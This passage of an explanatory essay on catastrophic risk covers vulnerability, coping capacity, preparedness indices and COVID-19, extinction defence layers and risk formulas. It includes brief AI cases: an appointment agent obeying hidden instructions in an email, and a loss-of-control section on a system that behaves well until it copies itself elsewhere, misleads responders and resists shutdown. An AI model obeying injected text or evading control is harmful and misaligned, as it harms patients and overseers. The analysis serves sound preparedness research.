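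This approach reveals weaknesses that make societies vulnerable to very different hazards. Like an asteroid impact, a large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause famine. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, while a system for deflecting asteroids would help in only one.

Suppose three disasters, one of them an asteroid impact, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century, and each would starve a billion people. Perfect asteroid defence would prevent a million expected deaths. A food programme that saved half the victims of each disaster would prevent 1.5 million. The real probabilities are not equal, and Avin and colleagues accept that an intervention's relevance to several risks does not by itself make it a priority. Its cost and its chance of working also matter.

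The classification has no table of prevention failures, because each scenario would split into many. A pandemic that starts because a government underfunded animal health checks calls for different reforms from one that starts with a laboratory leak. The classification works well for noticing missing scenarios, but this gap is serious for anyone using it to decide what to fix.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, an article first published in 2018, go further. They argue that researchers who concentrate on spectacular hazards miss slow declines in which a fairly small shock brings down an already fragile society. In their terms, a hazard is what kills people, a vulnerability is how they die, and exposure is where the two meet. They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

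| Kind | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes with being human | People cannot go long without food, water or air |
| Passive | Nobody acts | The world has no asteroid defence |
| Active | People act without enough care | Farmers everywhere depend on a few uniform crops |
| Intentional | Somebody keeps it for a purpose | A spy agency hides a software flaw so that it can use it |

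This adds an account of responsibility, which Avin and colleagues' critical systems lack. Passive, active and intentional vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, and they call for different remedies. For example, more research funding might produce an asteroid defence, but it would not persuade a spy agency to give up a security flaw it finds useful.

One objection to this view is that almost any social weakness can count as a vulnerability, so the term doesn't help anyone choose what to work on. Liu and colleagues' examples include distrust of government, dependence on markets, norms that favour large families, and newspapers that illustrate stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

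The objection is right about some of the examples, but others pass a reasonable test. Whoever proposes a vulnerability should name a hazard and a loss, and explain why the same hazard would do less damage if the weakness were smaller. Uniform crops pass easily, because one disease can destroy a whole harvest of identical plants. In a pandemic, distrust of government passes if it leads people to refuse a vaccine that works. A "monoculture" of ideology, another of the examples, would need a much more specific explanation.

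Passing the test shows that a weakness could make some loss worse, but not that it could end civilisation. The argument for slow collapse draws largely on past societies, none of which was global. Liu and colleagues also concede that vulnerability would hardly matter for hazards such as a physics accident that made the Earth uninhabitable, and that attempts to fix weaknesses may create new ones. Their case is strongest for moderate shocks, where a society's fragility could determine whether it survives.

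### Weak models and susceptible societies

In AI, "vulnerability" can refer to a flaw in a model or to a society's susceptibility to what the model does. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage its appointments. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them and deletes the diary. What counts as the vulnerability depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system:

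| System | Hazard | Vulnerability | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | An email with hidden instructions | It obeys text that it should treat as information | The developer |
| The hospital | An agent that deletes appointments | Staff have no other copy of the diary | The hospital's managers |
| The region's health service | A hospital that cannot treat its patients | Other hospitals have no spare beds | The health ministry |

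The faulty agent is the vulnerable system in the top row and the hazard in the middle one. An analyst who does not state the boundary first may count the agent's flaw twice, or may report that "vulnerability is low" because the model resisted most attacks in testing. The health ministry could not learn anything about spare beds from that result. Liu and colleagues' tables have this problem, since they list misaligned AI as a vulnerability and AI in general as an exposure, while most safety researchers would call both hazards.

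Developers test AI models for flaws much more often than anyone tests whether a society could withstand a model's failure, but proposals such as the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework aim to measure that ability.

### Whether dependence on AI raises vulnerability

A damage curve for an AI failure could plot the share of work lost against the length of the outage. Exposure grows if more hospitals adopt the same AI service, but vulnerability grows only if each hospital loses more from an outage of the same length, perhaps because its staff have forgotten how to work without the service. Liu and colleagues would class dependence on shared infrastructure as exposure, but this loss of skill fits the usual meaning of vulnerability.

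On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Most of them could presumably wait or do the work themselves. The outage showed that rival services can share a weak point, but it was too short to show much about the steeper part of the curve.

More direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so changes in the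 patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The experiment was small and tested people straight after a single task, but it suggests another way dependence can develop, in which newcomers never learn the skills they would need during an outage.

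Neither result means that people are worse off with AI overall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients when the software works, which it does on 99 days out of 100, and in 22 per cent when it fails. The average is 29.9 per cent, up from 28 per cent before they had the software, even though they now do worse than that on the day it fails. This works well for a single clinic, which can ask patients to come back the next day. It works less well for a society in which the software fails at every clinic, bank and power company at the same time.

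AI can also make society less vulnerable, for example by helping defenders to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them.

The evidence so far suggests that dependence on software can raise vulnerability to an outage, at least in tasks where people stop practising. Nobody can yet say how vulnerability changes with dependence across a whole economy. A hospital could start measuring its own vulnerability by switching the software off for a planned day each year, with extra staff on hand, and recording what goes wrong.

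## What coping capacity can and cannot do

A hospital's coping capacity when its software fails includes paper forms, spare staff and anyone who remembers how the ward ran before it had the software. This capacity is hard to measure because most of it goes unused until an emergency. Just before COVID-19, health researchers published an unusually thorough attempt to measure such capacity, and the pandemic soon tested their work in nearly every country.

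### Coping, adaptation and resilience

Adaptive capacity is the ability to change institutions and systems over years so that later harm is less likely or less severe. In a town that floods, rescue boats and shelters are part of coping capacity, while the power to stop people building on the flood plain is part of adaptive capacity. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, point out that the two can conflict, because coping usually aims to restore what was there and adaptation may require something new. If a council rebuilds every flooded house on the same spot within a year, it has coped well but left the houses as exposed to flooding as they were before.

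"Resilience" usually covers both low vulnerability and coping capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Resisting a shock counts as low vulnerability, since a town that resists a flood suffers little damage to recover from. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring resilience by how much welfare and functioning a society keeps over a set period after a disaster, which takes into account both the severity and the length of a disruption. For example, a town that loses a tenth of its water supply for thirty days loses three days' worth of water in total, while a town that loses half its supply for two days loses one day's worth.

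### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100. The questions covered how well each country could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and how unequal the society is. The average score was 40.2, and the United States and Britain scored highest.

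Only part of the overall score measures coping capacity. Response plans and hospital beds clearly belong to coping capacity, but safe laboratories make an outbreak less likely, and much of the risk environment is vulnerability. Testing the overall score therefore tests coping capacity only indirectly.

The United States and Britain both fared badly in the pandemic. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found that by October 2020 countries with higher preparedness scores had reported more deaths per head. The correlation was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the relationship were causal, it would mean that preparing for a pandemic made it worse.

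There are two less alarming explanations. Countries with few laboratories miss many of their COVID-19 deaths, so their recorded death tolls are too low. The disease was also far more dangerous for old people, and the rich countries that score well have older populations.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, allowed for both. For 183 countries they took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute. They then calculated:

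mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

Suppose an old country and a young one each had 20,000 excess deaths. At American rates for each age group, the old country would have had 40,000 and the young one 10,000. The ratio of actual to expected excess deaths is 0.5 for the old country and 2 for the young one, so the young country did four times worse after adjusting for age.

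Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. With income held constant, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. If that relationship is linear, a country 20 points ahead of another would have a ratio 0.84 lower, which is a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

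The link disappeared, however, when Ledesma and colleagues repeated the calculation with other estimates of excess deaths:

| Source of death estimates | Change in ratio per 5 index points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

Many countries in Africa and Asia lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths, and cite post-mortem studies in Africa which suggest that the true number was about ten times the official count. This is a fair argument for IHME's figures, but it means the finding depends heavily on estimates of unrecorded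 deaths. Two of the study's authors also produced the 2021 edition of the index, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by outsiders, found no such link. It compared 177 countries up to September 2021, looking separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. It adjusted for more background conditions, including smoking, body weight and altitude. Neither the index nor the other preparedness measures it tested was meaningfully associated with either outcome. It also used IHME's estimates, so the choice of death figures can't fully explain the disagreement.

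Countries where people had more trust in government and in one another tended to have fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40 per cent of the world's infections. That is far from certain, because countries where people trust one another differ from the rest in many other ways.

*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID-19 Response Capacities* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher index scores, three found fewer and three found no link, with one study counted twice because its result reversed during the pandemic. This count does not settle whether preparedness reduced deaths, because several of the studies could share a flaw in their data, since better-prepared countries may record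 infections and deaths more completely. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, the index had no link with reported cases, but a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer estimated infections after 100 days.

### Preparation or wealth

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the index mostly measures how developed a country is. The researchers limited their sample to 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoids most of the guesswork about missing deaths. They extended each country's 2015–2019 trend in deaths and calculated how far actual deaths exceeded it.

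In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality. Jang and colleagues then split the sample into advanced economies, which averaged 57.9 on the index, and emerging economies, which averaged 47.4. Within each group, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Using their model, they estimated 2021 excess mortality at 11.6 per cent for advanced economies and 28.3 per cent for emerging ones. They conclude that the index measures a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among countries at a similar stage of development.

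This is plausible, but the test is less decisive than it looks. Splitting 59 countries leaves two small groups, each with a narrower range of scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Wealth may also save lives partly by paying for laboratories and nurses, so comparing only countries of similar wealth may hide some of the benefit of preparation. The sample leaves out most poor countries, where a little more capacity might matter most. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared American states instead of countries and found mixed results.

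The findings agree more closely on which parts of the index matter. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, the risk environment had the strongest link with mortality, and the only one that remained when the death estimates were changed. Jang and colleagues also found it important, along with early detection. The health-system score did worse in both studies. Effective government seems to have mattered more than the number of hospital beds.

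That would help to explain why the United States came 41st among 57 high-income countries for mortality in Ledesma and colleagues' study, although it had the highest preparedness score of all. According to Baum and colleagues, the country scored well for training epidemiologists, but political interference prevented its disease-control agency from using what they knew. Boeing also mistook having a capacity for being able to use it when it assumed that the 737 MAX's pilots would react in time because they had switches that could stop the fault.

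New Zealand and Vietnam, the usual counterexamples, kept deaths low despite ranking only 35th and 50th. Both ranks are still well above average among 195 countries, so their success doesn't show that a country can do without preparation.

### Whether prediction is the right test

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that critics have misunderstood the purpose of these indices, which is to reveal gaps, such as a country having no laboratory able to identify a new virus. Filling the gap is "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good outcome, because leaders still have to use the laboratory and the public has to believe its results. Governments can hold one another to a promise to build laboratories, but not to having good leaders.

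They also doubt that a single number could measure how well a country did. The total number of deaths up to a given date combines several waves of infection and leaves out the economic and social harm caused by keeping deaths low.

This defence works well for a health ministry deciding what to buy. It is less useful to an analyst who wants to include coping capacity in a risk estimate, because a score can improve the estimate only if it predicts outcomes. Evidence could also overturn the claim that a capacity is necessary. If countries without it did as well against a disease as similar countries that had it, the capacity was not necessary, at least for that disease.

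COVID-19 was only one pandemic, and its risks fell mostly on the old. A disease that killed mainly children, or one that hospitals could cure if they had enough beds, might have produced a different ranking.

### Why catastrophes defeat coping

Emergency services can usually cope with a bad day because they have some spare capacity, and they fail quickly when it runs out. Suppose a region can treat 200 patients at once, and that 10 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 50 per cent of those who go without:

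| Patients needing treatment | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 400 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 800 | 20 | 300 | 320 |

Once the beds are full, twice as many patients means six times as many deaths. An estimate that divided harm by a fixed score for coping capacity would miss this jump.

The table also assumes that the nurses stay well. In a severe pandemic, some of them catch the disease and others stay at home to protect or look after their families, so the region might treat only 100 patients just as 400 arrive. Then 160 people would die. Jehn and colleagues describe an extreme case in which so many people stop going to work that electricity and industry fail. A disaster can also make the plan for responding to it inaccessible, and Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, advise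 against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

In most disasters, help comes from outside, as it did in 2010 when rescue teams and field hospitals flew to Haiti from countries that the earthquake had not touched. After a nuclear war or a worldwide crop failure, every country might need help and few would have any to give. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on how different regions might fare in global catastrophes, and found no place that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but would still need to keep trading. The assessment was based partly on how often the literature described a country as resilient, so the result depends as much on what researchers have studied as on the countries themselves.

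Coping also depends on people being able to recover. A town can rebuild its houses, and its council can investigate a bad response and do better next time. Human extinction would leave no one to rebuild or learn from mistakes. Other harms are permanent but not total, as when a language dies with its last speakers or copies of a dangerous model spread too widely to recall.

### Three layers against extinction

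Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. This meaning of "resilience" is much narrower than the usual one, since a world in which nearly everyone died could still count as resilient. Coping capacity matters mainly to response, although stored food and shelters also help survivors after a global catastrophe.

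A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents recovery for good. Suppose that for some threat c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent:

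p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

With c at 10%, g at 20% and e at 5%, the chance of extinction is their product, one in 1,000. Halving any of the three probabilities halves that chance. A cut of five percentage points would halve c, but it would lower g by only a quarter, and it would reduce e to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people could halve most often with the money available.

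It is usually best to spend on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each come first. For example, the first billion dollars spent on a layer might halve its probability of failure, the second might cut what remains by a quarter, and the third might cut the remainder by a tenth. Spending three billion on prevention alone would then reduce the chance of extinction to about one in 3,000, whereas spending a billion on each layer would reduce it to one in 8,000.

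The exception is when one layer is almost certain to fail. A large asteroid does global damage within hours of landing, so g is close to 1 and responders could do little about it. The money would do more good if it were spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food for the survivors.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify threats by how they get past each layer. Here are three of their examples, in simpler words:

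| Threat | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could end humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus | Terrorists release it | It spreads from person to person | People carry it wherever they live |
| An asteroid | Nature | It is huge from the outset | Dust stops crops from growing |
| An AI agent that wants to prevent interference | Its developers do not foresee the danger | One advance makes it far more powerful | It seeks out the survivors |

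A threat that grows in many small steps, like the virus, gives people the most chances to respond. They miss those chances if the danger is hard to recognise, if it moves faster than they can decide, or if it makes them stop trusting one another. A virus with a long incubation period is hard to recognise because it can cross a continent before anyone falls ill.

The formula is correct even when the layers share a weakness, but only if g and e are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. If terrorists have managed to build a virus, it may well be because governments cooperate badly, and they would cooperate badly on the response too. If g is then 60 per cent rather than 20, the chance of extinction is three times as high. An analyst who estimated each layer separately, under average conditions, would make the same mistake as the hospital that relied on its pharmacist to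 catch scanning errors.

### Measuring a society's capacity to cope with AI

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) to show how well a country could withstand the misuse of AI. It borrows the method of disaster indices and groups its indicators under vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. They worked out examples for two dangers that AI could increase:

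| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of attacks | Population health, hospital beds, crowding, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, number of security specialists, how quickly people install patches | Emergency plans, stocks of medicines, trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards, safer software design | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring, long-term planning |

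Gandhi and colleagues hope that developers will use such results when deciding how strict a model's safeguards should be in a given country. That makes sense for some harms, such as scams aimed at local people, but less sense for a cyberattack, because someone in a well-defended country can use the model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, produced some results that looked worrying. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, while the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 4.6. Only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, although an international index placed the country in its top tier. The trial also found that Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a pathogen.

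Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was adequately prepared, because they had neither defined how much capacity would be enough nor collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank near the top and still be unprepared if the countries above it are unprepared too. They listed likely improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better training for chemical and biological attacks, rather than attempting an overall score.

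Planners could use a scenario to set a baseline. They could suppose that an attack left 5,000 people needing an antidote within two days, then check how many doses the country had and how fast it could deliver them. This would give them an estimate of any shortfall in doses, which is more useful to a health minister than a rank, though its usefulness would depend on whether they had chosen the right scenario.

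Some of the indicators are weak. The trial used Australia's 1.8 million accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for its supply of security specialists, but most programmers are not security specialists. About 30 per cent of Australian businesses reported a cyber incident, compared with 20 per cent across the OECD, but this might mean either that Australia suffers more attacks or that its companies are better at noticing them. COVID-19 deaths were hard to interpret for the same reason.

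For biological attacks, the trial relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, so any doubts that remain about the index after COVID-19 also apply to this part of SCAF. SCAF's cyber indicators have not had a comparable test. Gandhi and colleagues call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment, which seems right. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) has since extended it to AI agents and to companies' contributions.

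### Adapting to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling what AI models can do will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards. Societies should therefore also reduce the harm that a given ability causes once that ability is widespread. The paper divides the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

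Some criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money. A law against the practice may deter some of them, which is avoidance. A bank's one-day delay on large transfers is a defence, and a scheme that refunds victims is a remedy. Only the refund is coping capacity in the strict sense. All three would still work if the criminals switched to an AI model unknown to regulators.

Adaptation takes time, and the time available depends on how fast dangerous abilities spread. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that societies have a short time to prepare for more capable open-weight models while the threats are still fairly limited. The PHP flaws in October suggest that for software this time may already be running out, since AI helped to build the attacks and many owners were slow to install the fix.

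Some governments have begun to act. In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute offered grants for research on protecting society from AI, and the United States told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. A 2025 presidential order called for a revision of the US policy. Australia published a voluntary safety standard in 2024, but Gandhi and colleagues report that the country's policy debate then moved away from safety and towards wider use of AI. They also found no sign that the Australian government used AI incident databases.

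The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other measures, including plans for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks and lessons in judging what is genuine online. It describes efforts so far as "uneven and largely untested". Many of these measures would be useful even without AI, so they are easier to justify, but it is hard to tell how much governments are doing because of AI.

### When nobody controls the AI system

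Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over an AI system to SCAF, but decided that nobody had yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. Another reason for the lack of work on the subject, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), is that many people assume such an incident would be unmanageable.

The pessimists have a serious argument that coping capacity might be close to zero against a capable AI system. Unlike a flood, such a system might read the evacuation plan and act before anyone carried it out. It might behave well until it had copied itself to computers its developer does not know about. It could disrupt the phones and networks that responders would need, or use them to mislead responders. If it had spread worldwide, no unaffected country could send help, and if it then killed everyone or took permanent control,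 people would have no second attempt. If coping capacity is that low, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' reasoning about asteroids implies that nearly all the money should go to prevention.

However, not every system that escapes control would be so capable. The rogue agents that broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems this year did not end civilisation. An AI system needs chips and electricity, so people may be able to stop it by cutting off a few large data centres if they act early enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that preparing for such incidents is much more feasible than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which remains technically uncertain.

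It also argues that ordinary coping capacity makes containment a more realistic option by reducing the harm that the response itself could do. Shutting down data centres or parts of the internet might stop a rogue system, but it would also cut off hospitals, banks and food suppliers. A government that expected thousands of deaths from the shutdown would hesitate, perhaps for too long. It could act sooner if hospitals could run for a week on paper and shops could take cash. These preparations would be just as useful in a power cut.

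The value of preparation depends on how many incidents people could contain at all. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible incidents involve a system that nobody could stop, and that unprepared governments would fail to contain 20 of the other 90, while prepared ones would fail to contain only 5. Preparation then reduces the number of disasters from 30 to 15. But if nobody could stop the system in 60 of the 100 incidents, and preparation reduced failures among the other 40 from 9 to 2, the total would fall only from 69 to 62.

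Nobody knows the real share, and it probably rises as models become more capable. Plans that would work against this year's agents could fail against their successors, and a government that had handled several small incidents well might be too confident to notice. That is a reason to rehearse against systems stronger than today's, and to be wary of any developer that cites a good emergency plan to justify taking a larger risk.

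## How the parts are combined into one estimate

To estimate how much an emergency plan is worth, a government has to combine the plan's effect with everything else that determines the harm, such as how often the event happens and how many people it reaches. Most published formulas multiply these factors. The formulas look similar but calculate different quantities, and some do not give an amount of harm.

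### Three formulas

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote theirs for AI researchers:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The formula that combines hazard, exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity is described as notional, and its signs mean only that the parts interact. The parts have no units, so researchers cannot use the formula to calculate a number of deaths. It serves as a checklist of four ways to reduce a risk.

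INFORM, the index of humanitarian risk, gives each country three scores out of 10 and takes the cube root of their product:

Risk = (Hazard & exposure × Vulnerability × Lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

INFORM multiplies a country's scores for hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity, then takes the cube root to return the result to a scale of 0 to 10. A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 has a product of 64 and a risk of 4. Because INFORM scores the lack of coping capacity, it multiplies by that score instead of dividing by it. Weak buildings count under hazard and exposure, because how easily a building collapses depends on the type of hazard. "Vulnerability" covers poverty and other conditions that make any crisis worse.

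The methodology report for the 2017 edition of INFORM explains that the scores use proxies where no probabilities are available. A score of 6 therefore doesn't mean twice as many expected deaths as a score of 3. The index is meant to identify countries that may need international help. Japan has the world's highest score for natural hazards, 8.3, but scored only 2.3 overall in the 2024 edition, which counts as low risk. The low overall score suits the index's purpose, since Japan can mostly look after itself, but it is a poor guide to how much an earthquake would destroy.

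Catastrophe models, which insurers use, keep real units:

Expected deaths per year = event rate × people exposed × share fatally hurt × share the response does not save

Suppose that a dam above a city fails on average once in 100 years, and that a million people live below it. The flood would kill 5 per cent of them if nobody came to help, and rescuers can save four in ten of those:

0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 300

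If the dam failed, 30,000 people would die. Multiplying that by the event rate gives an average of 300 deaths a year. An analyst can check each input separately, for instance by using a damage curve for the share of people killed.

Formulas with the same four parts can combine them differently. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from climate science to the EU's AI Act. In this version, "response" includes preventive measures and lowers the likelihood of harm, while the other parts determine its severity. In the dam example, "response" would cover both the engineers who inspect the wall and the rescuers. If someone used a "response" score from this scheme in the catastrophe model, the inspectors' work would be counted as the rescuers'.

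### Parts that depend on each other

The calculation for the dam assumes that the rescuers can still work after the flood. If the water also destroys the fire stations and the roads, they save nobody, and the last term rises from 0.6 to 1:

| | Average deaths per year | Deaths if the dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers save 40 per cent | 300 | 30,000 |
| The flood destroys the rescue service | 500 | 50,000 |

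Multiplying still works here if the analyst uses the rescue rate for the day of the flood.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer even when each average is correct. Suppose half of all dam failures are slow leaks and half are sudden collapses. Without rescue, a leak would kill 2 per cent of residents, and rescuers would fail to save a fifth of those. A collapse would kill 8 per cent, and rescuers would save none of them. The average share of residents who would die without rescue is still 5 per cent, and the average fraction of those whom rescuers fail to save is still 0.6, as before. But a leak kills 4,000 people and a collapse kills 80,000, so the average failure kills 42,000, and the annual average is 420 deaths rather than the 300 found by multiplying the averages. The simple product is too low because rescue works worst in the floods that hurt the most people.

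Computer security has a similar problem. *Defense in Depth* (2019) shows that when defences tend to fail together, a defender needs more or better ones to reach the same level of risk. It also finds a larger effect in the opposite direction when attackers are alike, as hackers in close communities may be, presumably because a defence that stops one of them stops most of the others.

### The audit of INFORM

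Parts can also overlap because they measure the same thing. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) checked INFORM for this overlap in Lagüera González and Smallenbroek's *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (2024), which covered 74 indicators for 191 countries.

Across countries, the scores for vulnerability and lack of coping capacity had a correlation of 0.77. The hazard and exposure score was less closely related to them, with correlations of 0.59 for vulnerability and 0.48 for lack of coping capacity. Socio-economic vulnerability, which is half of the vulnerability score, correlated more strongly with lack of coping capacity (0.90) than with the vulnerability score itself (0.81). The auditors thought it might fit better under coping capacity but called the difference small.

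The overlap arises partly because many indicators could go under either heading. When INFORM added maternal mortality, it described the indicator as a sign of both structural vulnerability and coping capacity, then put it under coping capacity.

If the scores for vulnerability and lack of coping capacity both mostly reflect how developed a country is, development makes up two of the three factors in the product. A poor country that scores 2 for hazard and 8 for each of these gets a risk of 5.0, while a rich country that scores 8 for hazard and 2 for each gets 3.2. INFORM's designers partly intended this, because governments can do more about poverty and weak institutions than about earthquakes. But the higher score does not show that the poor country faces more harm. This matters because the UN's humanitarian office has used the index as one input when deciding how to allocate money.

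The hazard score captures 86 per cent of the variation in human hazards such as war, but only 45 per cent of the variation in natural hazards. Countries' exposure to earthquakes, coastal floods and cyclones has almost no relationship with their overall scores. The auditors point out that natural hazards seldom occur in the same places (a landlocked country can't have a coastal flood, for example), so any average of them loses information.

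The rest of the audit was favourable. Almost 90 per cent of the data points were observed rather than estimated. Of the 29 groups of indicators, 23 passed a test of whether they measured a single underlying thing. The auditors also recalculated the index 5,000 times, changing the weights by up to a quarter, filling gaps in the data in different ways and adjusting a detail of the averaging. Only 17 of the 191 countries usually fell into a different risk class from the published one, and only nine had scores that varied by more than one point out of 10.

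Lagüera González and Smallenbroek concluded that the index is reliable, which seems fair for its scores and classes. The simulations show that the ranking does not depend much on minor choices of method. They do not test whether high-scoring countries go on to have more crises, and the auditors say that statistical soundness is not sufficient. The auditors also work for the JRC, which according to INFORM leads the index's scientific work, so an outside audit would be more convincing.

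The auditors' standards also suit an index better than a risk formula. The auditors prefer correlations between 0.30 and 0.95 among parts of the same score, because a single number can then summarise them well. But someone deciding whether to spend money on reducing vulnerability or on improving the response would prefer parts that measure different things.

### Attackers who choose their targets

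The dam does not fail more often because the rescue service is weak, but an attacker might choose a city for that reason. American homeland-security analysts have nevertheless used a product, in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that this formula could misdirect spending on defence. The National Research Council agreed in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) that a simple product does not work when the terms depend on each other. Attackers look for targets that are weak and valuable, so guarding one target changes the probability of an attack on the others. Analysts who ignore this will overestimate the benefit of guarding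 a target if attackers go elsewhere, or underestimate it if attackers give up.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) give the example of an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

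A simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should guard against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so a successful attack by plan A has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The expected deaths are:

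| Defence | Attacker cannot investigate B | Attacker can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy guard against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light guard against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence differs between the two columns, although the targets are the same. The attacker chooses A with a probability of zero in one column and 40 per cent in the other, so no fixed figure for "threat" could be right in both.

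Supporters of the formula replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider information they do not have. They suggested that a defender who is unsure what the attacker can learn should choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the table, that option is the light guard against both, since its worst result is 144,000 deaths rather than 180,000.

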